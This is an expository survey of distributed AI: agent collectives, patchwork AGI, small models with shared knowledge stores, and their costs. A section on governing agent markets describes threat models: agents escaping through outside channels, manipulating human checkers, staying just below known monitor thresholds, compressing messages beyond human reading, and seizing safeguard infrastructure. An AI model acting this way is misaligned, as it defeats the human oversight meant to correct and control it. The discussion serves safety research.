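# Distributed AI systems with shared external knowledge stores

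## What it means to spread an AI system across many parts

In a distributed AI system, several parts each do some of the computation and together produce the result. The parts may be chips, sections of a neural network, or complete programs that send each other messages. Some of these systems also have a shared store of knowledge outside the models, such as a document archive or a database, which many parts can read and sometimes write to. Developers already build such systems on a small scale, but nobody has settled how capable they can become. Many small models with a good shared store might do the work that now takes the strongest models, or advanced capability might depend on a single large model that combines knowledge and reasoning.

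### Models, agents and the links between them

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set by training. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and every layer of the network updates that list using the tokens before it. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

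A model's context is the set of tokens it receives for one such computation, and its context window is the hard limit on their number. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that design rockets, puts the windows of current frontier models at 128,000 to more than a million tokens. The usable length is often much shorter because models reason worse as the context grows. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats this effect as a second, lower limit. The model has to recall anything outside its context from its weights, and researchers call what is stored there parametric knowledge.

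A language model alone only turns text into text. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, runs the tools the model calls and adds their output to the context for the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. A system may be able to do things that none of its models can do alone, so what is true of a model is not necessarily true of the system, or vice versa.

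Retrieval means finding items in a store and giving them to the model as input. How long this takes depends on the bandwidth of the link to the store, which is how much data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the reply. Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *TripleKV*, measured both kinds of waiting on a server that runs agents. Moving one agent's saved context of about 5 gigabytes from disk into memory took 1 to 2.5 seconds, and doubling the bandwidth would roughly halve that. The agents' tool calls, such as web searches and page visits, had median latencies of up to 10 seconds. More bandwidth would do little to shorten these calls, since the replies are short and most of the delay comes before they arrive.

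### Distribution and externalisation

Distribution divides an AI system's computation among parts, and externalisation moves knowledge out of the part that reasons. A designer can choose either without the other, though people who talk about distributed AI often treat them as one choice.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses "externalization" broadly, to mean moving any burden out of the model's internal computation into lasting structures that people can inspect and reuse. These structures include stored knowledge, written procedures, and fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents. The paper draws on Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts to explain why this helps. A shopping list, for example, replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognising it on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, a model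 with an external store can find a fact in a passage of text instead of having to produce it from its weights.

The simplest of the four combinations is a single model that answers from its weights, which is neither distributed nor externalised. Adding a searchable archive makes the knowledge external but keeps the reasoning in one model. This is the ordinary form of retrieval-augmented generation, which the review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as now the standard way to supply knowledge that a model's parameters lack. A system is distributed but not externalised if several copies of a model debate, each arguing from its own weights and reading the others' answers.

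*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) tests a small system that is both distributed and equipped with an external knowledge store. Its agents look for faults in audio recordings from a vehicle interior. An orchestrating agent hands tasks to subagents, each with its own context, and the domain knowledge is kept in an ordinary file that an agent opens only if its model chooses to. The experiments bear on a claim by Zhou and colleagues that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changes around the model rather than to the model itself. In the fault-detection benchmark, no harness design could overcome the limits of a weak model, and design choices began to matter only once the model was capable enough to use them. This result covers one kind of task and one family of models, but it is a measurement, whereas the claim by Zhou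 and colleagues is a reviewers' judgement.

### Where a designer can split a system

Whether a system counts as distributed depends on the level of description. Even a single model that answers from its weights may be too large for one chip. Several chips then each hold some of the weights and, for every token, pass hidden states to one another over very fast links.

A single model can also be divided internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Jaiswal and colleagues ran, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The experts are trained together in one run rather than as independent specialists, and none is useful alone.

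One level up, the cut falls between a model and its store. A query goes one way and passages of text usually come back.

At the highest level, the parts are whole agents that exchange text. Each has its own context and sees another agent's material only if it is sent. This separation saves computation, as an example in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) shows. A model compares the tokens in its context with one another, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the context's length. Five agents with 4,000 tokens each need 5 × 4,000², or 80 million, comparisons, while one agent with all 20,000 tokens needs 20,000², or 400 million. The 320 million comparisons saved are those between one agent's material and another's. If two facts matter only in combination and different agents hold them, one fact must therefore be written out and sent. Hildenbrand and colleagues warn that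 such handovers can introduce misunderstandings and omissions, and that an early error can spread to later agents.

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, while a token is a single choice from a vocabulary. Parts that exchange text therefore need far less bandwidth than chips that share a model, but they also transmit less information. Hardly anyone doubts that a capable model can run on many chips, but people disagree about the two upper levels, where the parts communicate in text.

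### Three routes for domain knowledge

A model that needs specialized knowledge, such as acoustics or a company's internal procedures, can get it in three ways. Hildenbrand and colleagues distinguish these by where the decision to use the knowledge is made.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on documents from the field, which stores the knowledge in its weights. The model can then use that knowledge at every step without a search. But each correction requires more training, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that it is hard to trace where a fact in the weights came from. Tang and colleagues also note that the developer needs access to the weights, which many commercial providers do not give, and that the extra training can damage the model's existing abilities.

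A retrieval module leaves the weights as they are. It searches an indexed archive for text relevant to the prompt and adds what it finds to the model's input. The designer, not the model, chooses the archive and the selection method in advance.

An agent can also fetch the knowledge itself, choosing during the task whether to search, what to search for and how often. This suits tasks in which the need for a fact only becomes clear partway through, but it requires the agent to detect when it lacks information. Tang and colleagues describe models as poor at judging the limits of their own knowledge, so an agent with an excellent store may still answer from memory and get it wrong.

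AI systems kept knowledge separate from reasoning long before language models. The expert systems of the 1980s had a knowledge base, which held facts and rules about a subject, and an inference engine, a general program that derived conclusions from them. Mycin, a well-known early example, was built for medical diagnosis. Specialists could often maintain the rules without a programmer, and the program could display the rules that led to a diagnosis. People still cite easy correction and traceable answers as reasons to put a language model's knowledge in an external store. The separation was cleaner in expert systems because the inference engine contained no medical knowledge, whereas a language model learns facts and reasoning from the same training text. Some expert systems also had several specialist programs that posted partial solutions to a shared workspace called the blackboard.

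### A thousand agents and one store

A hypothetical system has 1,000 agents. Each agent runs a model with 3 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second. After every 500 tokens, it queries a store shared by all the agents and gets back 2,000 tokens of text.

If we ignore the time spent waiting and reading, each agent sends a query every 10 seconds, so the store has to answer 100 queries a second. Together the agents write 50,000 tokens a second and receive 200,000. A model processes its input in parallel, so reading is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Writing goes token by token and is limited by how fast the chip can move data out of its memory. Each round adds 2,500 tokens to an agent's context, so a window of 128,000 tokens would be full after 51 rounds, or about eight and a half minutes. The agent would then have to discard or condense some of its context.

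The size of a round is realistic. In the four benchmarks that Jaiswal and colleagues used, a turn typically added 1,000 to 2,500 tokens, and a task could involve up to 100 calls to the model. The number of agents is less realistic, since the researchers ran at most 20 at a time on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models).

All the agents on one server can share a single copy of the model's weights, because the weights do not change while the model runs. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes, so separate copies for a thousand agents would take up 6,000 gigabytes. Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Warp-Cortex*, tried sharing the weights of a model with half a billion parameters, and found that one agent took 0.93 gigabytes of memory and 100 agents took 2.22. Agents with different specialisms can share weights too. *ForkKV* (2026) describes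 servers that keep one base model and swap in adapters, small sets of additional weights, for each specialist.

Contexts are much harder to share than weights. To avoid reprocessing the whole context for every new token, a model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for each token it has read. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this cache takes 96 kibibytes per token, or 4.6 gibibytes for a context of 50,000 tokens, and the GPU that Jaiswal and colleagues used had room for about six such contexts alongside the weights. With 20 agents running, the saved contexts came to 127 gibibytes, nearly four times the available space. Only four to nine requests ran at any moment, while the other agents waited for a tool, their turn or their context to load from slower storage. If the 3-billion-parameter model needed as much memory per token, 1,000 contexts of 50,000 tokens would take about 4.5 tebibytes, several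 hundred times as much as the shared weights.

Agents can use less memory by sharing a cache or keeping less context. *PolyKV* (2026) had 15 agents read a single compressed cache of the same document, which took 97.7% less memory than 15 separate full caches. Sharing works when all the agents read the same text, but agents that send different queries to a store mostly read different texts. The low memory figures in *Warp-Cortex* depend on cutting the context that each side agent sees by about 98%. Ruiz Williams reports how much memory this saved but no test of how well the agents reasoned with the remaining context. The paper's figure of 1,000 agents on one consumer graphics card is a projection.

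When "lightweight" describes an agent whose model is small compared with the strongest of its time, it refers mainly to computation per token. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so the agents in the example need about 6 billion. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about the same, although it stores ten times as many parameters. An agent can need little computation per token and still have a context that takes up most of the server's memory.

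Opinions differ on whether such a system could match the strongest single models. One view is that capability can come from many agents that together complete tasks too large for any one of them. Another is that a small model can do advanced work if it reasons well and can look up what it does not know in an outside store. The view opposing both is that advanced capability needs one large integrated model, because knowledge and reasoning depend on each other and too much is lost when separate parts have to pass messages.

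## The case for capability held by many cooperating agents

An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner even though none of its employees could build one alone. People who expect AI to develop in a similar way think a group of agents could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that humans routinely do, even if every agent falls well short of it. The idea is older than language models, and its supporters have differed over how capable each agent needs to be.

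### From mindless parts to patchwork AGI

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, began developing a theory of this kind in the early 1970s and published it as *The Society of Mind* in 1986. He wanted to explain how intelligence can arise from parts that have none. When a child stacks blocks, a process called Builder only controls which other processes run and when, while See, Grasp, Place and Release each do one small job. Minsky called these processes agents, though they are far simpler than a program built around a language model. He thought the power of intelligence came from the diversity of these parts, not from any single principle. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Push Singh warns against taking the word "society" too literally, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialised. The theory also concerns parts that evolved and learned together in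 one brain, so it gives little reason to expect that separately built programs would work together equally well.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied the idea to the AI industry. Many writers had assumed that advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals, although the economist Robin Hanson had argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 that progress would be spread over many systems. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems translate, design, plan or test, and some develop new services. General intelligence then belongs to the whole collection. If no existing service can do a task, the collection can build a new service that can.

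Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) considers groups of agents that are each generally intelligent and may begin as identical copies. Ngo compares them to humans as chimpanzees might see us, in that no single human was clever enough to take over the world but millions with a shared culture were. This is an argument that numbers and cooperation add capability, but it doesn't show that agents without general intelligence could acquire it by working together.

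Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, make that stronger claim in *Distributional AGI Safety*, calling it the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, companies build agents for their own purposes and connect them, and at some point the network can do everything a general intelligence could, perhaps without anyone having planned it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to automated corporations whose members are already AGIs and might together become superintelligent.

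Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue from the philosophy of science. They expect deep intellectual breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents, just as they think most human breakthroughs have come from diverse communities of researchers. Neither paper reports an experiment, so the case depends on whether its premises are true.

### Uneven skills and tasks that divide

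A patchwork needs agents that are good at different things. Tomašev and colleagues point out that models can solve PhD-level problems but fail at easy ones. A harness designed for a particular field adds to this unevenness, since it often makes the agent worse at other work.

One objection is that single models are gaining the abilities they lacked. Tomašev and colleagues cite measurements in which most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, which made those measurements, has since estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). That is about the longest its tasks can measure reliably. A model with a long time horizon can still be better at some tasks than others, so the estimate doesn't refute the premise that single models are uneven.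 But the hypothesis also predicts that general capability will appear in a group of agents before it appears in a single model, and each improvement in single models makes that less likely.

The work also has to be divisible. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, agent A has to produce a financial report. It asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the system has a capability that no member has. However, the example is weak because one agent with a search tool, a document parser and a code interpreter would have the same capability. The case for a group is stronger when the material exceeds one context window or the work needs models trained on different data, both of which their paper mentions.

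Drexler gives a more general reason to expect large tasks to divide into parts. Learning organic chemistry requires little knowledge of financial management, mechanical engineering or customer relations, and a manager who coordinates all four needs to know only a small part of each. A single system that did all this work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

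Ngo concedes that training a system as a whole makes its parts fit together efficiently, which is why he thinks a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating. But he argues that a group is more flexible because it can redesign how its members exchange information. A commenter on his essay replied that brains are hard to modify for reasons that may not apply to AI systems. If they don't, a single AI system could also be flexible.

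### Finding the right agent and paying for it

Someone or something has to match each task with an agent that can do it. Drexler suggests a method that neural networks already use for other kinds of matching. One network turns a description of the task into a list of numbers, *t*, and another turns a description of each service into a list of the same length, *s*. The system then computes their cosine similarity:

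(*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and, for long lists, close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. The task goes to the service with the highest score. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service that nobody has built yet. A service that develops new services covers a large area but takes longer to respond. Matching tasks to services this way scales well (Drexler cites a product search over billions of items), but a high score only means the descriptions match, so the chosen agent may still do the task badly.

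Once the system has found an agent, it must be able to give that agent the work. Tomašev and colleagues stress the importance of standard protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data sources and tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. They expect the network to remain sparse, and general capability to come late or not at all, if connecting agents stays difficult. If it becomes very easy, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it.

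A shared protocol doesn't prevent the handover errors that Hildenbrand and colleagues warn about. Supporters reply that AI groups have advantages over human ones. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange data very fast, and that one coordinator could deal with every member without layers of management. Singer and Garzino Demo add that models with different methods don't get annoyed with each other, and they call the remaining computational overhead manageable and often negligible.

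The example with 1,000 agents suggests that this is too optimistic. If each agent sent the coordinator a report of only 100 tokens, one round of reports would take 100,000 tokens and fill most of a 128,000-token window. The coordinator could read the reports in batches, but it would then have to summarise them and lose detail, much as a layer of managers does. Researchers can study how much a team loses this way by giving a team and a single agent the same task and the same amount of computation.

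The economic case assumes that specialists cost less than one system that does everything. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, raises the serious difficulty that developers now train one general model at great expense and adapt it cheaply to each task. Suppose a separate system costs $1 trillion to train for each task, while a general model costs $999 billion once, plus $1 billion for each adaptation. For 100 tasks, separate systems would cost $100 trillion, and the general model would cost about $1.1 trillion.

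Drexler accepts much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his own review of the report, he writes that he had expected specialised systems, but language models instead provide many services with one technology. He maintains that generality makes specialisation easier because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role. The essay that criticises him also expects specialists to survive, since a smaller model adapted to one task costs less to run. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists may keep a slight price advantage even if frontier models become much cheaper. But the savings must also cover the cost of coordination, and low prices are only a reason to use many agents, not evidence that the agents would be more capable together.

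### Whether copies of one model can be diverse

To explain why a group should be more capable, Singer and Garzino Demo rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled groups of problem solvers with different methods. Each solver improves a solution until its method finds nothing better, and then another solver takes over. The group stops only where every member is stuck. If each of three agents gets stuck at a fifth of the possible stopping points, and their weaknesses are unrelated, all three get stuck at only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of them. Three agents with identical methods would all get stuck at the same fifth. The model also assumes that the members agree on which of two solutions is better, which is easier to arrange for a program with a test suite than for a scientific theory.

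According to Singer and Garzino Demo, diverse groups have two further advantages. First, these groups don't settle too early on one answer. For decades most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. Second, a group can have both cautious and bold members, whereas a single investigator has to compromise between accuracy and originality.

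All of this depends on the agents making different mistakes, and copies of one model may not. Singer and Garzino Demo accept this objection for two common designs. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't count as a diverse team, because their joint training gives them the same blind spots. A model that criticises its own answer is also a poor check, because the critic has the same gaps in its training data. Drexler had cited a mixture-of-experts model as evidence that AI systems divide labour spontaneously, which can still be true because dividing work doesn't require independent judgement.

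Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. The simplest is to sample with more randomness, so that copies of one model try less likely continuations. Prompts can also give the copies different perspectives, for example by asking one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest differences come from separate models with different training data or architectures. They claim that prompts can bring the benefits of diversity without a second model, which is hard to reconcile with their criticism of self-critique. The two personas may notice different things in a report, but neither can recall a chemical interaction missing from the training data they share. An outside store could supply the missing fact, but it would not correct a shared habit of reasoning.

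The 1,000 agents in the example all run one model, so they could differ only in sampling, prompts and what they retrieve. Replacing that model with ten different ones of the same size would add only 54 gigabytes of weights, which is little compared with the memory the agents' contexts could take up. Saving memory is therefore a poor reason to keep the agents identical. Tomašev and colleagues give a better reason, which is that copies of a single base model are less likely to work at cross purposes. A designer may have to choose between agents that cooperate easily and agents that catch each other's errors.

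### What tests of single models could miss

Developers mostly test and align one model at a time. If general capability can appear in a network first, each model could pass its tests while the network had abilities nobody had examined. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system. The network's capability could also rise suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better orchestration program, one that divides tasks and chooses agents more skilfully, might raise it. No model would have changed, so a rule requiring new tests for new models would not apply.

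They propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by what it can do. A group would qualify if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. To apply this test, someone must first decide which agents belong to the group, which is hard because agents can copy themselves, start subagents or disappear. Under the proposal, monitors would therefore map the traffic between agents and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The group may also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow jobs, the result would still count as a patchwork AGI under the proposal, but in a weaker sense.

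### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. The main layer is a controlled market in which agents trade services. It builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others. That paper calls such a market a "sandbox economy" and uses "permeability" for how much events inside and outside it affect each other. Agents would reach outside data only through approved interfaces, and people would check payments and other consequential actions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, but that every channel to that world is a possible escape route. Agents might also produce more requests than people can check, or manipulate the people who check them.

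In the market, each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. Before a high-risk task, it would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied.

One proposal would charge agents a fee for adding text to a shared store, and the fee would rise the more the text resembled what the store already held. Duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for every other agent. If 1,000 agents each saved a summary of the same document, for example, a query could return 2,000 tokens of near-identical text. The fee would discourage this, but the authors admit that some redundancy is useful and that the scheme would need a way to estimate what new information is worth.

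The other layers apply to individual agents, monitoring and the law. Overseers must be able to stop an agent and any work it has delegated. Monitors should keep their alarm thresholds secret, because agents may learn to stay just below a known limit. Courts could hold a group of agents liable as a single entity, as they do with corporations, and insurers could charge more for risky agents. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents might undercut careful ones. The hope is that buyers will pay extra for certified agents.

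They also suggest that a group may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the processes inside one model. Ngo similarly hoped that agents would be easier to interpret if they had to communicate in a standard language, especially with limited bandwidth. A commenter objected that limited bandwidth would lead agents to compress their messages, and that well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who cannot decode it. The market would help only if it also required messages that people can read.

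Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet fully developed. The scheme also needs some central infrastructure, such as the identity registry and the monitoring system. If a powerful company or the patchwork AGI itself took control of that infrastructure, it could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. Tomašev and colleagues call for ways to hold the infrastructure's operators accountable, but they do not work out what these would be.

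## The case for small reasoning models that share an outside store of knowledge

A group of agents needs knowledge to do skilled work, and today much of that knowledge is stored in the weights of large models. Some people would rather move it into a shared store and keep each model small. They expect a model with a few billion parameters, or even one billion, to do advanced work if it reasons well and looks up missing knowledge in the store.

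### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gave this idea its popular name, the "cognitive core", in 2025. He explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across vast amounts of internet text. Karpathy thinks this has two unrelated effects: the model picks up facts and develops general methods for solving problems. He wants researchers to find ways to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the methods.

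Karpathy favours small models only partly because of cost. He also suspects that models rely too much on remembered facts, which may be why agents do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. A model can memorise a random string of characters after seeing it once or twice in training, which no person can do. He considers poor memory an advantage for people, because it forces them to learn patterns that apply more widely. This hunch rests on a comparison between models and people, and Karpathy calls such comparisons imperfect.

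He also likens a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. Patel quantified the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights hold 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits per training token. Its key-value cache grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token of context, which is 35 million times as much. The ratio exaggerates the gap, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits and the rest of the cache is computed from the text. But it helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter better with the chapter in its context.

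The largest models have around a trillion parameters. Karpathy thinks they need so many because most internet text is rubbish, and compressing it uses parameters that reasoning doesn't need. A strong model could select better training data, and a small one could then learn from the strong one through distillation, in which the small model learns the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next token. If a text continues with "five", ordinary training penalises the guesses "5" and "sausage" equally, whereas the large model's probabilities show that "5" was nearly right.

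Small models have already improved a great deal. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* compares GPT-3, which had about 175 billion parameters and scored about 44% on the MMLU test, with a later model that had about 3 billion and scored about 65%. However, MMLU mixes general knowledge with language and mathematics problems, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning has been separated from factual knowledge. Karpathy would remove obscure details from a model but leave it some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything could not think anything through by itself.

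*A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, made a similar prediction a few weeks before Karpathy's phrase caught on. Its author admits that nobody knows how to train a capable model without also making it a great memoriser. One commenter suggested supplying the relevant facts alongside each training passage, so that the model would gain nothing by memorising them. The commenter also suggested rewarding a model for finding one good continuation, because estimating the probability of every likely continuation takes more knowledge. A reply proposed that a large model write out the facts a task requires and a small one do the rest, which would make the large model the store of knowledge.

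### What a designer would gain

The most direct gain is that the model no longer has to hold rare facts in its parameters. Large models have memorised telephone numbers, email addresses and the first 824 digits of pi. In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler proposes an outside store of machine-readable records (QNRs). He finds it implausible that training a trillion-parameter model is the best way to store the 824th digit of pi. He would keep common sense and frequently used skills in the weights and most other knowledge outside. Goedecke similarly asks why a model looking for an important email should run its computation through weights that store the order of the kings of England. This wastes more computation when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, because it uses those weights again for every token.

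Retrieval adds computation, though. In the example with 1,000 agents, each agent writes 500 tokens and reads 2,000 per round. At 6 billion operations per token, that takes 15 trillion operations per agent, four-fifths of them for reading. An ordinary model with 15 billion parameters could write the same 500 tokens from memory with the same amount of computation. A trillion-parameter model that used all its weights would need about 67 times as much, but a mixture-of-experts model of that size that used 30 billion parameters per token would need only twice as much. The saving in memory is more certain. At two bytes per parameter, either trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the small one takes up 6, while the store can sit on cheaper disks.

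A store also makes corrections easier. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a country gets a new head of state, someone changes one record, and every agent that looks it up afterwards gets the new version. The 1,000 agents in the example share their weights, so a new set of weights would also correct them all at once. A store helps more when the agents run different models, each of which would otherwise need its own update. But changing the record doesn't correct text that an agent has already retrieved, or knowledge that a developer has copied from the store into a model's weights for speed, which Drexler expects in some systems.

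People can also inspect the sources, since a store can keep a source with each record, as Drexler points out in the 2025 essay *Large Knowledge Models*. *A Technique of Pure Reason* adds a safety argument. A model may write out reasoning that differs from the process that produced its answer, but a model without facts of its own must request the ones it uses, and overseers can read those requests. This would work only to the extent that the model lacked the facts, and a log of requests shows which facts the model received but not how it used them.

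The cost of building a store can be divided among its users, as the cost of training a large model already is, but a store can also outlast the models that use it. *QNR prospects* (2022), a review of Drexler's proposal, complains that each new version of a model like GPT-3 learns the basics again from scratch. If 20 successive or competing models used a store that cost $100 million to build, each would bear $5 million of that cost, plus a share of the maintenance. But the owners have to be willing to share. The reviewer imagines Wikipedia adding machine-readable entries to its pages, but expects companies to keep the most valuable material, such as detailed models of the economy, to themselves.

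### A store of vectors instead of text

Drexler's proposal, set out at length in *QNRs* (2021), also changes what the store contains. The store would hold quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), which replace the words of a text with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meanings) and its grammar with a graph (a set of items joined by links). Models would learn this language in training rather than use one designed by people. They would translate existing text into QNRs, reason with them and add their conclusions to the store.

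Drexler (2021) argues briefly in *Language for Intelligent Machines* that a language combining embeddings with graphs can express everything that text can, and more. An embedding can stand for any word, as well as for things that no word describes, and a graph can represent the structure of any sentence, as well as structures that no sentence has. Models might still not be able to use such a language well, and Drexler treats its practical superiority as a separate claim that needs a much longer argument.

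A list of roughly 100 numbers can specify a face more closely than a paragraph of description, which would fit many different people. Drexler expects lists of numbers to have a similar advantage over text for meanings that nobody can picture. A graph could hold the network of interactions between the proteins in a yeast cell, with an embedding for each protein and a link for each interaction. Prose could list the same links, but a model would have to rebuild the network every time it read the list.

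A store of this kind could also record partial knowledge. In ordinary logic, a variable is unknown until it receives a value. Drexler would let a value be partly constrained and allow later evidence to narrow it. If one experiment showed that a protein binds some metal and another showed that the binding site is small, the store could narrow the range of candidate metals without choosing one. A writer can express this in words, but each reader has to reconstruct the meaning, and each rewriting may lose some of it. In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler compares this loss to rounding error.

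Richer records take up more space. A vector of 1,000 numbers at two bytes each occupies 2,000 bytes, about as much as 500 tokens of English text at four bytes per token. Drexler proposes a fixed vocabulary of embeddings, so that the store can hold a short code in place of each vector. But replacing a vector with its nearest match in the vocabulary loses some detail, and a smaller vocabulary loses more.

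A more serious difficulty is that separately trained models usually represent the same meaning with different numbers. They could share a store of vectors only if they had reliable translators or used a common semantic space, which is an agreed assignment of numbers to meanings. *QNR prospects* identifies the need for such a standard as a possible obstacle. Its author had hoped that volunteers could add concepts one at a time, but found signs that this would lower the quality, so the store might need more central management than Wikipedia has. Text needs no new standard because every language model can already read it.

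Storing records as vectors also weakens the argument that people could inspect the store. Drexler expects people to be able to translate many records into words, at least roughly. In the worst case he considers plausible, they could tell that a record was about stars and not molecules, but not which claim about stars it contained. A citation would then show where the record came from, but no one could check whether the record matched its source.

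A commenter on *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* doubted that a readable store would make the whole system readable, because if opaque representations of the world are useful, training will tend to produce them in any unconstrained part of the system, such as the agents' own weights. Drexler replied that a designer can give each agent only the resources its task requires, and that agents can send difficult problems to cloud services. A small model does have less room for hidden knowledge, but if the cloud services run large models, the hardest reasoning still happens in one.

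### Records that outlast the agents

More recent versions of the argument focus less on vectors and more on what agents learn from their work. According to Zhou and colleagues, developers can move memory, skills and protocols out of a model's weights. Memory holds facts, unfinished work and records of earlier attempts, so an agent can resume a task after its context is gone. Skills are written procedures that save the model from inventing a method each time, and protocols prevent some misunderstandings with tools and other agents. A programming agent, for instance, could load a project's conventions from memory, follow a skill for testing changes and use a protocol to run the tests, which would make the task easier for the same model.

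The review by Zhou and colleagues supports moving some burdens out of a model's weights, but it doesn't conclude that weights are obsolete or give a size to which the model could shrink. Knowledge in the weights saves a search and lets a model handle many kinds of task without special preparation. External material also takes up space in the context, so an agent that loads a long procedure has less room for the facts it needs to apply it.

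*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a knowledge layer that belongs to no single agent. Companies replace their agents within months, and each agent's discoveries usually stay in its weights, its context or a private memory. Under the proposal, agents from many organisations would contribute to shared records, which later agents could test and revise. The paper defines a unit of knowledge as κ = (*c*, *f*, *C*, π, ρ). The table shows these five parts for a lesson about online shopping. The lesson comes from the paper, and the other entries are illustrative.

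| Part | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *c* | Content | If checkout times out after payment, check the order history before retrying |
| *f* | Form of storage | Text |
| *C* | Conditions and exceptions | One shop's current website |
| π | Provenance | The purchase attempts that led an agent to this rule |
| ρ | Status | Inferred; no other agent has tested it |

The conditions matter because a lesson may concern the website or only the agent that learned it. A new model can use the fact that orders sometimes go through after a timeout, but it may not need a prompt that helped its predecessor. Gao and colleagues also require records that people and other systems can read and revise directly. They therefore don't count a store of vectors as explicit knowledge, even if developers can update it without retraining a model. Their proposal conflicts with Drexler's on this point.

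They think the weakest stage today is the one between collecting knowledge and using it, when someone or something must merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and draw general lessons. They express the aim of this stage as choosing a reorganisation *T* of the store *K* that gives the highest value of

E[*u*(*R*(*T*(*K*), *X*, *q*))] − λ|*T*(*K*)|

Here *q* is a request and *X* is supporting material such as observations. *R* is the reasoning that produces a result, and *u* scores that result for correctness, evidence and honesty about its status. E averages the score over the requests the store should serve, including ones nobody anticipated, so saving answers to old questions isn't enough. The last term penalises size, weighted by λ. A further rule forbids shrinking the store by discarding the conditions and evidence behind a record.

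This formula describes the purpose of the stage, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that it can be optimised directly. They hypothesise that better processing will bring larger gains than more raw material, and they propose to test this against agents that work from the original records. They also expect strong language models to help maintain the layer. Large models may be necessary to build such a store even if small agents can use it.

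### What has to be true

The case for these models depends on reasoning still working after facts are removed from the weights. Goedecke doubts that reasoning and facts can be separated so neatly, because people learn a method from concrete examples and may depend on those examples to apply it. He also cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which a large model had internal patterns for broad concepts such as "animal" or "pet", while a small model had only one for "dog". If good reasoning depends on such abstractions, and they need many parameters, a store of facts won't replace them. Experiments that move facts out of the weights can directly test whether reasoning still works without them.

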